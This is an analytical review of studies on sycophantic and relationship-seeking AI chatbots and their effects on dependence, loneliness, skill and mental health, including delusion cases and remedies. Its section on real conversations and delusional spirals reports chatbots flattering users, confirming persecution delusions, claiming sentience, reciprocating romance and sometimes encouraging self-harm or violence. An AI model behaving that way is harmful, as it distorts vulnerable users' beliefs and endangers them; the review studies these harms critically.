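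In the second study, the sycophantic AI also gave people more certainty than the neutral one did (by 0.39 standard deviations). The researchers conclude that sycophantic AI provides the support people associate with close relationships. It seems to provide the same kinds of support, but the study can't show that it provides as much, because participants didn't rate a conversation with a friend.

In the third study, 592 people named someone they would normally ask for advice, discussed their situation with a sycophantic or neutral AI, and then predicted how a conversation with that person would go. Compared with people who used the neutral AI, those who used the sycophantic one expected to need slightly more effort to make the other person understand them (0.18 standard deviations). They also felt more strongly that they had talked the problem through enough (0.26 standard deviations). The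 second effect could do more harm, because someone who feels finished with a problem may never hear a friend's objection to their plan. But the study measured expectations after a single chat, not whether people later talked to the person they had named.

### Three weeks of personal advice

The fourth study tested whether such effects last or build up. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic AI, a neutral AI, a challenging AI or no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks on topics such as relationships, careers and habits. The no-AI group only filled in surveys at the start and end. The table compares the sycophantic group with the neutral group.

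| Outcome | Difference in standard deviations | Statistically reliable? |
|---|---|---|
| Inclination to ask the AI for advice, relative to close friends and family | +0.19 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | −0.20 | Yes |
| Time spent with others | −0.03 | No |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 | No |
| Intellectual humility | +0.01 | No |
| Rating oneself above the average person | +0.06 | No |

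The two reliable differences are small. Average satisfaction on a seven-point scale was 5.51 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group, a gap equivalent to about one person in five answering one point lower. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had used the sycophantic AI would be less satisfied about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the AI made no difference.

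The drop in satisfaction is also less certain than its place in the paper's title suggests. The researchers preregistered satisfaction as an exploratory measure, not as one of their four main outcomes. Only one of those four, participants' preference for advice from AI over advice from people close to them, differed reliably between the sycophantic and neutral groups. When a study measures many things, one or two may differ by chance, so another study needs to confirm the drop.

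Ibrahim and colleagues think that the sycophantic AI lowered satisfaction by making human company seem worse in comparison. People in the neutral group felt better understood by other people than by their AI, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction between the groups. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers could not randomly assign how well understood people felt. Someone who had a disappointing two weeks with friends would report both less satisfaction and a narrower gap, whatever the AI had done.

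The paper also describes participants as becoming nearly as likely to seek advice from the sycophantic AI as from friends and family. The difference between the groups appeared early and then persisted, although the word "becoming" may suggest a steady drift. Of the measures taken after each session, only feeling understood by the AI rose over the three weeks. So the study shows that people quickly come to value a sycophantic AI as an adviser, but gives little evidence that their need for it keeps growing. The study ended when the conversations did, so it can't show whether the preference lasted.

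Both groups talked to an AI, so these main results don't show whether people who used the sycophantic AI ended up less satisfied with their social lives than people who used no AI.

### Liking the AI less and missing it more

Dependence can grow even as a person's enjoyment fades, as happens with some addictions. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial that looked for this pattern in 2,028 British adults, who talked to an AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". The friendlier versions joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences and showed an interest in the user, while the colder ones were formal and distant.

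In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because people found the relationship-seeking versions less engaging than they had at first and the colder ones more engaging. They never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful. Yet people who used those versions reported an average of 6 points more sadness when conversations ended. This sadness grew by about 2 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the relationship-seeking ones.

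Kirk and colleagues interpret this as an early sign of people wanting something more while liking it less. The evidence for growing attachment is fairly weak, because most of the rise came in the final week, when participants knew they were about to lose daily access. People may feel a little sad at the end of any month-long routine. The difference between the friendly and cold versions is better evidence, since both groups knew they were about to lose access.

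The subject of conversation affected reliance more than the AI's manner did. The researchers randomly assigned people to discuss either personal and emotional topics or British politics. Their measure of reliance covered wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, acting on its advice and using its information. Friendly versions of the AI raised reliance by 2.7 points, while personal topics raised it by 8.6. The gap between personal and political topics grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. Part of the gap is expected, because a conversation about tax policy gives people little advice to act on. But its growth suggests that repeated personal conversations can build a habit of turning to the AI.

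An AI can be friendly without being sycophantic, and vice versa. This difference may help explain why the two trials found opposite trends in how well people felt the AI understood them. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, the feeling grew slightly with both the sycophantic and the neutral AI, while in Kirk and colleagues' study it fell by 1.7 points a week across all versions. The trends may also differ because Kirk and colleagues also asked whether people felt connected to the AI, and because many of their participants were discussing politics.

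An earlier four-week trial found no significant effect of the chatbot's style or the subject of conversation on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the AI or problematic use. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice. They also varied whether the conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended.

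People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on these outcomes, but the researchers did not assign how much people used it. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, but lonely people may also have used it more. The lack of an effect from the assigned conditions does not show that chatbots are harmless, because the trial had no comparison group that went without one. Comparing one third of the participants with another gives about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations, so the trial could easily have missed effects as small as those that Ibrahim and colleagues found.

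### Does talking to AI make people lonelier?

A trial that compares AI use with ordinary life is a more direct test of this. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked a randomly chosen half of their French participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports 12,365 participants in total.

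The group that talked to AI became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood than the control group. They found the conversations pleasant, but they also ate more dinners alone and, according to Osmonbekov, spent less time in person with friends and family.

Random assignment makes this good evidence that the daily conversations caused the changes. But the trial was so large that, if everyone completed it, it had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of only 0.05 standard deviations, a quarter of the size of the effect on satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found. A statistically significant increase in loneliness could therefore be too small for most people to notice.

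It is also unclear what about the conversations caused the harm. Fréget told Osmonbekov that an AI conversation might reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, leaving someone less inclined to go out or call somebody. If so, a sycophantic AI would probably be worse than a neutral one, but participants used ordinary tools, and the trial did not vary how much the tools flattered them. The control group also had no daily task, so the harm might have come from spending time each day on one's problems, which could lower a person's mood even if they wrote about them in a notebook.

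UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a smaller trial that did include a writing task. The researchers gave 296 students in their first semester at university one of three daily tasks for two weeks: texting another student picked at random, talking to a chatbot that acted as a supportive friend, or writing a single sentence in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. The chatbot did no better than the journal, though there was no sign that it made students lonelier than journaling did. The result suggests that someone who spends an hour with a chatbot instead of a person can miss the benefit of that person's company.

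The finding that people spent less time with friends seems to conflict with Ibrahim and colleagues, who found no difference in social time. The comparison groups could explain this. If daily conversation with any AI takes time away from other people, a sycophantic AI and a neutral one would do so about equally, and only a comparison with ordinary life would show the effect. Ibrahim and colleagues could also have missed a small difference, since their margin of error was about 0.15 standard deviations if their four groups were equal in size.

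Loneliness can be a cause of AI use as well as a result of it. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. When the researchers measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, greater chatbot use predicted more loneliness later. With a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict a later loss of connection. The study lasted much longer than any of the trials, but the researchers did not assign chatbot use, so other events, such as a bereavement or a move to a new city, could have increased both loneliness and chatbot use.

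Some people may still benefit. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness. Someone who would otherwise talk to nobody gives up little human company by talking to an AI. But lonely people often feel somewhat better over time anyway, so a decline in loneliness is hard to interpret without a comparison group.

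### Asking AI to decide

Dependence can also be a habit of letting the AI judge personal matters. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) measured how often people ask for this. They define "oracle" requests as those that ask the AI for an interpretation, verdict, decision or finished personal message, rather than for help working something out. For example, "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" is an oracle request, but asking what might affect whether the criticism was fair is not.

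To follow individuals over time, the researchers recruited 52 regular users of ChatGPT or Claude, who let an AI classify 140,834 of their messages from December 2022 to August 2026. Among subjective personal questions, the odds that a person's question was an oracle request rose by 40% a year. If half of someone's such questions were oracle requests one year, about 58% would be the next. The number of messages each person sent also doubled every year.

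The rise in oracle requests depends on what they are compared with. As a share of all messages, including those about coding or facts, they did not change significantly, partly because people asked the AI to write fewer personal messages for them. When these writing requests are excluded, oracle requests did rise as a share of all messages. In a much larger public collection of ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, the share of oracle requests did not change significantly either, though people increasingly asked the AI to interpret situations and other people's behaviour.

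The 52 donors are also unlikely to be typical. The researchers selected people who already used AI for personal questions, and most of those who qualified did not complete the study. Models improved greatly over these years, so people may have asked for more verdicts because the answers had become more useful. The requests also don't show whether people followed the verdicts they received.

The donors' reactions are closer to evidence of dependence. Before seeing the analysis, only 12 of the 52 correctly identified the kind of personal request they made most often. Afterwards, 23 said they used AI more than they would like, while 25 thought their use was about right. One wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" Nineteen said they intended to make fewer oracle requests, but the study did not check whether they did. The results screen may have encouraged such answers through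 its unflattering wording, which described oracle use as asking AI to "tell me what to think or do".

To test whether sycophancy causes these requests, the researchers classified 95,405 messages from Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the sycophantic AI, 5.5% to the challenging AI and 4.4% to the neutral one. Each participant sent about 94 messages, so the difference is roughly one extra request per person over three weeks. Because the trial assigned the AIs at random, the AI's behaviour probably caused the difference. But the challenging AI had about the same effect as the sycophantic one, so flattery can't be the whole explanation. People may ask for more verdicts from an AI that takes sides.

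Sycophancy slightly raised the number of oracle requests, but the change over time did not differ between the three AIs. Similarly, the preference for the AI's advice appeared early and then held steady. So either something else caused the rise in the donors' data, or sycophancy takes longer than three weeks to produce it.

People also seem to ask machines for decisions more readily than they ask strangers. In another experiment in *LLMs as Oracles*, 520 people discussed a personal decision with a partner labelled as an AI or as another participant. Oracle requests made up 20.0% of messages to the "AI" and 11.1% of messages to the "human". Both partners were AI models, but the one posing as a person was told to talk like one, which may explain some of the difference.

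### Do doctors get worse without AI?

The best-known evidence that AI erodes skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths. The centres used the AI on some days but not others. They compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. The same 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, performed both sets. Their detection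 rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian study, found no such drop. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they had it and after it was removed. The study counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, so the table's percentages can be compared within each row but not between the two studies.

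| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after introduction or removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last phases in either group. They suggest that the studies disagree because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If so, AI may have made the Polish doctors less attentive on the days without it. A true loss of skill seems less likely, because they had an average of nearly 28 years' experience and had used AI for only a few months. Budzyń and colleagues likewise suspect that people who get used to such support become less motivated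 and focused without it.

The two results are also closer than they look. For experienced doctors, the Norwegian margin of error includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors' last phase came, on average, well over a year after their first, so they should have improved with practice. That improvement could have hidden a loss caused by AI.

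Neither study can establish that AI caused a change in skill. As part of a randomized trial, the Polish centres used the date to decide whether the AI was on. This allows a fair comparison between examinations with and without AI in the same period, but the comparison before and after AI was introduced was not randomized. Poland suspended its national screening programme at the start of 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and those patients may have had fewer adenomas. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come for an examination.

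Another reason for caution is that the Polish doctors' detection rate with the AI on was 25.3%, also below the 28.4% they achieved before AI was introduced. Either they had become so much less careful that the AI couldn't make up for it, or something else about the patients or the work had changed.

The measured benefit of AI also depends on the comparison group. Detection with AI was 2.9 points higher than in examinations without AI in the same months, though this difference could be due to chance, and 3.1 points lower than in the months before. Budzyń and colleagues point out that if using AI makes doctors worse when they work without it, trials that compare examinations with and without AI will exaggerate how much AI helps.

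To show that AI erodes skill, researchers could randomly assign some doctors to use it for several months and others to work without it, then test both groups without AI. They would need to retest both groups later, because a lapse in attention should fade once the AI is gone, while a lost skill would take practice to recover.

Trainees may respond differently because they are still forming the skill. An AI that marks every suspicious spot could teach them what to look for, or it could keep them from learning to search for themselves. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later independent work of endoscopists who had trained with and without AI, and reported better quality among those who had trained with it. But it used past records from only six doctors, so the result could have come from differences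 in talent between two or three of them.

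## Who is most susceptible?

People who trust AI more are more likely to accept its wrong answers. In Shaw and Nave's first study, a chatbot gave tempting wrong answers to some puzzles. A person who scored one standard deviation higher on trust in AI had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer, which would mean, for example, a chance of about 93% instead of 80%. People who scored higher on fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, followed fewer wrong answers. A score one standard deviation higher would mean a chance of about 48% instead of 80%.

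People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, consulted the chatbot less and solved more of the problems for which it had a wrong answer. When they did consult it, they were not reliably better at rejecting its mistakes, although they were better at this in a pooled analysis of Shaw and Nave's three studies, with 1,372 people.

In the second study, only trust predicted how often people followed the chatbot. This is compatible with the first study because the second study's analysis combined right and wrong answers. An intelligent person who accepts more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones may follow the chatbot as often as anyone else.

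The link with intelligence may reflect skill at the puzzles rather than a general resistance to AI. Someone who can work out that the ball costs 5 cents will notice that 10 cents is wrong, whoever suggests it, but might still accept a chatbot's wrong answer about contract law. The link with trust is also hard to interpret, because Shaw and Nave measured trust after the puzzles. Relying on the chatbot for several answers, without learning that some were wrong, may have led people to report more trust in it.

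Beck and colleagues avoided this problem by asking some of their participants about their attitudes to AI a week before they checked the emissions figures. These attitudes predicted performance better than demographic factors. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate, while people who favoured automation accepted more wrong figures. But suspicion helped in this task because four of the seven suggestions used to measure performance were wrong. Someone who rejected all seven would have been right 57% of the time, compared with 43% for someone who accepted them all. With an assistant that is right 95% of the time, the same suspicion could make people less accurate.

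### Who is more affected by flattery?

In the quarrel experiments, Cheng and colleagues tested whether the effects of affirmation varied with people's demographics, personality and attitudes to AI. Few of these made a reliable difference, and the researchers conclude that "almost anyone can be susceptible". The main exception was in the first experiment, where affirmation did more to convince people who viewed AI favourably that they were right. The effect grew by about 0.3 points for each unit on the attitude scale. Since the average effect was about 2 points, affirmation probably swayed many people with less favourable attitudes too. Affirmation also had a larger effect on people who saw the adviser as objective.

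The lack of other differences doesn't show that everyone is equally susceptible. Detecting a difference in effect between two groups takes many more people than detecting an average effect. In the live chats, affirmation lowered people's willingness to repair the relationship by 0.49 points on average. Judging from the margin of error, the effect would have had to differ by about 0.76 points between two equal-sized groups, such as older and younger people, for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is larger than the average effect. If affirmation had affected one group twice as much as the other, the analysis would probably not have detected it.

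Experience with AI doesn't have a consistent effect. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, chatting with AI moved weekly users further from their initial leanings than it moved less frequent users. Weekly users may have learned to discount the AI's agreement, or they may have deferred to it more, which would lead them to accept more wrong answers on a puzzle. Shaw and Nave's participants who trusted AI more also consulted it more. In the 2004 experiment by Johnson, Gardner and Wiles on flattery from computers, only experienced computer users responded to the praise.

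### Why the same people may not fall for both

To reject a wrong answer, people need to notice that it conflicts with something they know or can check. Intelligence and a willingness to think both help. But if a chatbot calls the baker's plan brave, she has no fact to check the compliment against, and she would like it to be true. Intelligence may not protect her, and could even help her think of reasons why she deserves the praise. Her need for reassurance may matter more. In Chan and Sengupta's research on the department-store leaflet, flattery had a stronger effect on people who had just written about one of their own faults.

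Trust may also matter less for flattery than for ready-made suggestions. In the quarrel experiments, people trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but the reply influenced their judgment about as much. An unexplained answer to a puzzle is worth adopting only if its source is reliable, but an argument that someone behaved well can persuade them whatever its source, because they can remember details that support it.

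This explanation is tentative because the studies used different people, tasks and measures of trust. None of them gave the same people both unwarranted praise and wrong answers, so they did not test whether people who accept one also tend to accept the other.

### Risk factors in real conversations

In their analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Sharma and colleagues also looked for four "amplifying factors", which they expected to make the AI more likely to distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. The table gives their definitions and the rates of severe cases that Anthropic published.

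| Factor | Example of a severe case | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | The user is in acute crisis or may be in immediate danger | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | "I don't know who I am without you" | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance | "I can't get through my day without you" | 1 in 2,500 |
| Treating the AI as an authority | The user calls Claude "Master" and submits to its judgment | 1 in 3,900 |

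When these factors were more severe, Sharma and colleagues more often found moderate or severe potential for distortion, and more often found signs that distortion had occurred, such as regret about a message. Attachment and treating the AI as an authority were most strongly linked to these signs.

Some of this association comes from the method, because the same AI model rated both the risk factors and the distortion from the same conversation, and their definitions overlap. For example, someone who tells Claude "you know better than me" is treating it as an authority and probably also handing over a decision, which can count as potential for distortion. The rates are also per conversation, not per person, so someone in crisis who starts ten chats in a week counts ten times.

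Most conversations with people in crisis were not rated severe for potential to distort beliefs, values or actions. Severe vulnerability was more than twice as common as those three severe ratings combined, so this would hold even if every one of them had come from a conversation with a person in crisis.

Sycophantic validation was the most common mechanism in conversations where Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs. In one group of conversations, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or government agencies were persecuting them. Over 30 to 50 exchanges or more, Claude treated ordinary events such as technical glitches as proof, using phrases like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". In another group, it agreed that users were prophets or gods. Users usually sought this confirmation and built on it. In most of the groups, the problem grew worse as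 the conversation went on.

### Delusions, self-harm and lawsuits

Journalists and some doctors call the most serious cases "AI psychosis". Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often involving hallucinations or delusions, which are beliefs that persist despite contrary evidence. The Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, has documented almost 300 cases, according to Chandra and colleagues.

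In November 2025, two legal organizations filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging harms that included dependency, delusions and suicide. The press also widely covered the suicides of Sewell Setzer III, 14, who had used Character.AI, and Adam Raine, 16, who had used ChatGPT. A lawsuit presents one side's account, so the filings alone don't establish what part a chatbot played.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites these events, among others, and describes in detail what such conversations contain. The researchers collected the chat logs of 19 people who, by their own or their family's account, had suffered psychological harm. Some answered a call for volunteers, and others came through the Human Line Project or journalists. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o. An AI model labelled all 391,562 messages for 28 features,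 and agreed with human raters 77.9% of the time on a sample.

Moore and colleagues report signs of sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages in one part of their paper and more than 80% in another. Their broad definition of sycophancy includes summarizing what the user has just said, which a good listener also does and which appeared in 36.3% of messages. Good listening is a less plausible explanation for the 37.5% of messages in which the chatbot attributed great significance to the user or their ideas, or the 21.2% in which it presented itself as sentient. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. Nine of the 19 users developed pseudoscientific theories, such as ways to travel faster than light.

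All 19 users expressed romantic interest in the chatbot or friendship towards it. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within its next three messages. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. Romantic messages may have kept people talking, but people who were already deeply involved may also have been more likely to express romantic interest.

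The chatbots responded inconsistently to people in danger. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of these cases, but encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. Users expressed violent thoughts about others in 82 messages, and the chatbots discouraged violence in only 16.7% of these. The paper gives two figures for how often they encouraged violence, 17% and 33%. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

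### Did flattery cause the illness?

Moore and colleagues set out to describe harmful conversations, and their sample can't show how common these are or what caused the harm. All 19 people in it had reported harm, and the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion. They also had no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well. If those users' chats contain just as much sycophancy, then sycophancy doesn't explain why these 19 became ill. Even if the harmed users received more flattery, their delusions could have prompted it, since someone who claims to have solved physics gives a chatbot more to praise.

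When someone becomes ill after a chatbot flatters them, the flattery may have caused the illness, worsened it or merely accompanied it. Suppose a man who has started sleeping three hours a night tells a chatbot that he has discovered a new law of nature. The chatbot calls the discovery historic, and two weeks later he is in hospital. The praise may have kept him up working on his theory until he became ill. He may already have been ill, and the praise made him worse. Or he might have ended up in hospital just as soon without the praise. The chat log could look the same in all three cases, because it doesn't record his medical history, his drug use or what he would have done without a chatbot.

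Some cases of psychosis among chatbot users will also be coincidences. ChatGPT had reached a billion weekly users by 2026, according to Conlon and Schwardmann. If 1 in 5,000 of them developed psychosis for the first time each year, that would be 200,000 people, even if chatbots had no effect. Many people who are already unwell also use chatbots. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites OpenAI data showing signs of severe mental distress in over a million ChatGPT users. So the few hundred cases reported so far could include many coincidences, but many others could be unreported.

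Doctors' case reports supply some of the medical background that chat logs lack. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice. Even if the chatbot didn't cause his illness, it could have harmed him, because someone who distrusts their doctors may delay treatment. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) reports a case of new-onset psychosis, in which the chatbot more plausibly helped start the illness. But a single case can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 literature review, concludes that the existing reports can suggest mechanisms but can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

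Teams at Stanford and UCSF, a medical university in San Francisco, plan to compare patients' chat logs with records of their mental health history and treatment, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. This could show whether symptoms began before the heavy chatbot use, though symptoms that came later could still have another cause.

### How common are cases among patients?

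Known cases of psychosis linked to chatbot use are rare, even among people receiving mental health care. A study of records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center, published in October 2026, covered 215,712 such patients over more than three years. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that 28 of them, or about 1 in 7,700, had psychosis linked to chatbot use. A preprint of the study, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, says the researchers searched the records for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI". This search would have missed patients whose doctors never asked about chatbots or didn't write down the answer.

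Another 28 patients had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. A delusion about AI is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot caused it. People with psychosis have long built delusions around new technology, and Moore and colleagues cite a 1919 account of patients who believed a machine was controlling them.

The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 64% of the 28 cases linked to chatbot use and was the subject of the delusion in another 21%. It rarely seemed to have set off new symptoms. They based these judgments on doctors' notes and a clinically unvalidated rating system, and early symptoms are easy to miss. They may have misjudged, in either direction, whether some patients' symptoms began before they used the chatbot.

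About 61% of these patients were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 29% of those who had delusions about AI but no recorded use of it. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. A chatbot that confirms their first explanation could be particularly harmful at that stage. But the difference may also exist because first-episode patients are younger and use chatbots more, or because doctors ask new patients more questions.

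In the study, 24 of the 28 cases appeared after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model, in May 2024. This is weak evidence against that model in particular, because more than half of the study period came after the release, and chatbot use and doctors' awareness of the problem both grew over the same months.

A Danish study searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, according to PsyPost. Moore and colleagues report that it found 38 whose mental health a chatbot may have harmed, or about 1 in 1,400. That rate is higher than the Vanderbilt result, but the two don't conflict because the Danish figure isn't limited to psychosis. Neither study can give a rate for the general population, because both covered only people already receiving psychiatric care.

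The risk may also depend on which chatbot people can afford. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* reports that all three tested versions of ChatGPT often responded inappropriately to prompts that expressed psychotic thinking, though GPT-5 did better than the free version. The researchers point out that people at risk of psychosis may be more likely to be poor, and therefore less likely to have the better model.

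### Are adolescents at greater risk?

Participants in the main flattery experiments were adults, with an average age of 38 in the quarrel experiments. The evidence on adolescents comes mostly from surveys and individual cases. In *Digital Echo Chambers*, Aquilina (2026) cites a survey of almost 11,000 people aged 13 to 17 in which 25% said they used chatbots for mental health support. Moore and colleagues cite a survey of American teenagers in which 13% used generative AI for emotional support. These figures show that many teenagers turn to chatbots for support, but they don't show whether teenagers are more easily influenced than adults.

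Aquilina also describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to hospital with delusions, hallucinations and total insomnia. Her parents had found thousands of messages she had sent to a chatbot, starting three months earlier. The chatbot had told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and when she asked about past lives, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. The replies may have fed her delusions, but she also had a slight fever and cold symptoms, and her doctors investigated possible physical causes.

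Adolescence is also when the early signs of schizophrenia and related disorders often appear. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a research review, notes that this period overlaps with the ages of heaviest generative AI use, and that people at higher risk of psychosis are more likely to use digital media in problematic ways. Chatbots may therefore reach many young people just as they become vulnerable. But some of them would become ill while using chatbots heavily even if the chatbots played no part.

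## What makes people less susceptible?

People can learn when to doubt an AI, even though they can't easily change their age, intelligence or need for reassurance. Companies can also change how a chatbot presents its answers or make it flatter less, and governments can require them to. The simplest remedy is to warn people that the AI makes mistakes.

### Warning people about mistakes

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested such warnings in three experiments. Participants looked at pictures of tissue and diagnosed a fictitious disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common. For the first 60 pictures, an AI suggested a diagnosis, and it was wrong on ten of them, which all had the same mix of colours. Participants then classified 25 more pictures without the AI, which showed whether they had learned to make the same mistake.

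In the first experiment, with 175 students, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about accuracy. The other two experiments, with 198 and 243 people recruited online, used a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of picture that the AI got wrong.

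| Experiment and message | With the AI on | After the AI was off |
|---|---|---|
| 1: no information | 29% | 19% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: general warning, no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing an AI's errors works better than stressing its accuracy. In the first experiment, the "20% wrong" group did better than the "80% correct" group, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The "20% wrong" group reliably outperformed only the group with no information, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted pictures. By then, people with no information were following more of the AI's wrong suggestions, while the "20% wrong" group had stayed cautious.

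The general warning nearly halved these errors in the second experiment, but in the third it made no significant difference while the AI was on. Across the two experiments combined, the error rate was about 24% with the warning and 32% without it, so the warning probably helps a little. But people who never had the AI made far fewer errors than either group. The task was easy, so the AI's correct suggestions helped little, and a more useful AI would do better in this comparison.

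The evidence that warnings prevent lasting habits is also weaker than it appears. After the AI was turned off in the third experiment, unwarned people made significantly more errors than people who had never used it, and warned people did not. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly.

People can know that an AI makes mistakes without knowing which suggestions to check. In the first experiment, the group with no information estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, close to the true 17%, but still followed its wrong suggestions most often.

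Teaching people more about AI may not help either. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025), some high-school students read a text about how ChatGPT works and where it fails. The students then solved maths puzzles with its suggestions, half of which were wrong. The text did not significantly reduce how often they accepted wrong suggestions, but it led them to ignore more of the right ones.

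### Rewards, feedback and answering first

People might catch more errors if they had a reason to look for them and could see when they missed one. Shaw and Nave tested this in their third study, in which 450 people solved the same kind of puzzles with a chatbot that was sometimes wrong. About half earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they got it right.

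| | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the chatbot's wrong answers | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Followed the chatbot's right answers | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Accuracy without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Accuracy when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Accuracy when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |

Pay and feedback more than doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong answers, without making them reject more of the right ones, whereas general suspicion would lead people to reject more of both. But people also became much better at solving the puzzles alone. Compared with working alone, access to a wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by about 12 points without pay and feedback and about 19 points with them. That difference could be due to chance, because each person solved only one puzzle alone, but there is no sign that pay and feedback reduced the harm from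 a wrong chatbot. They may have worked mainly by getting people to think harder about every puzzle.

The study can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Quick feedback is also rare outside a laboratory. The baker from earlier would learn that her resignation letter had the wrong date only when her employer objected, and she might never learn whether leaving was a good idea.

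Another approach is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, so this approach helps most when the AI is often wrong. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Committing first did not make the task take longer.

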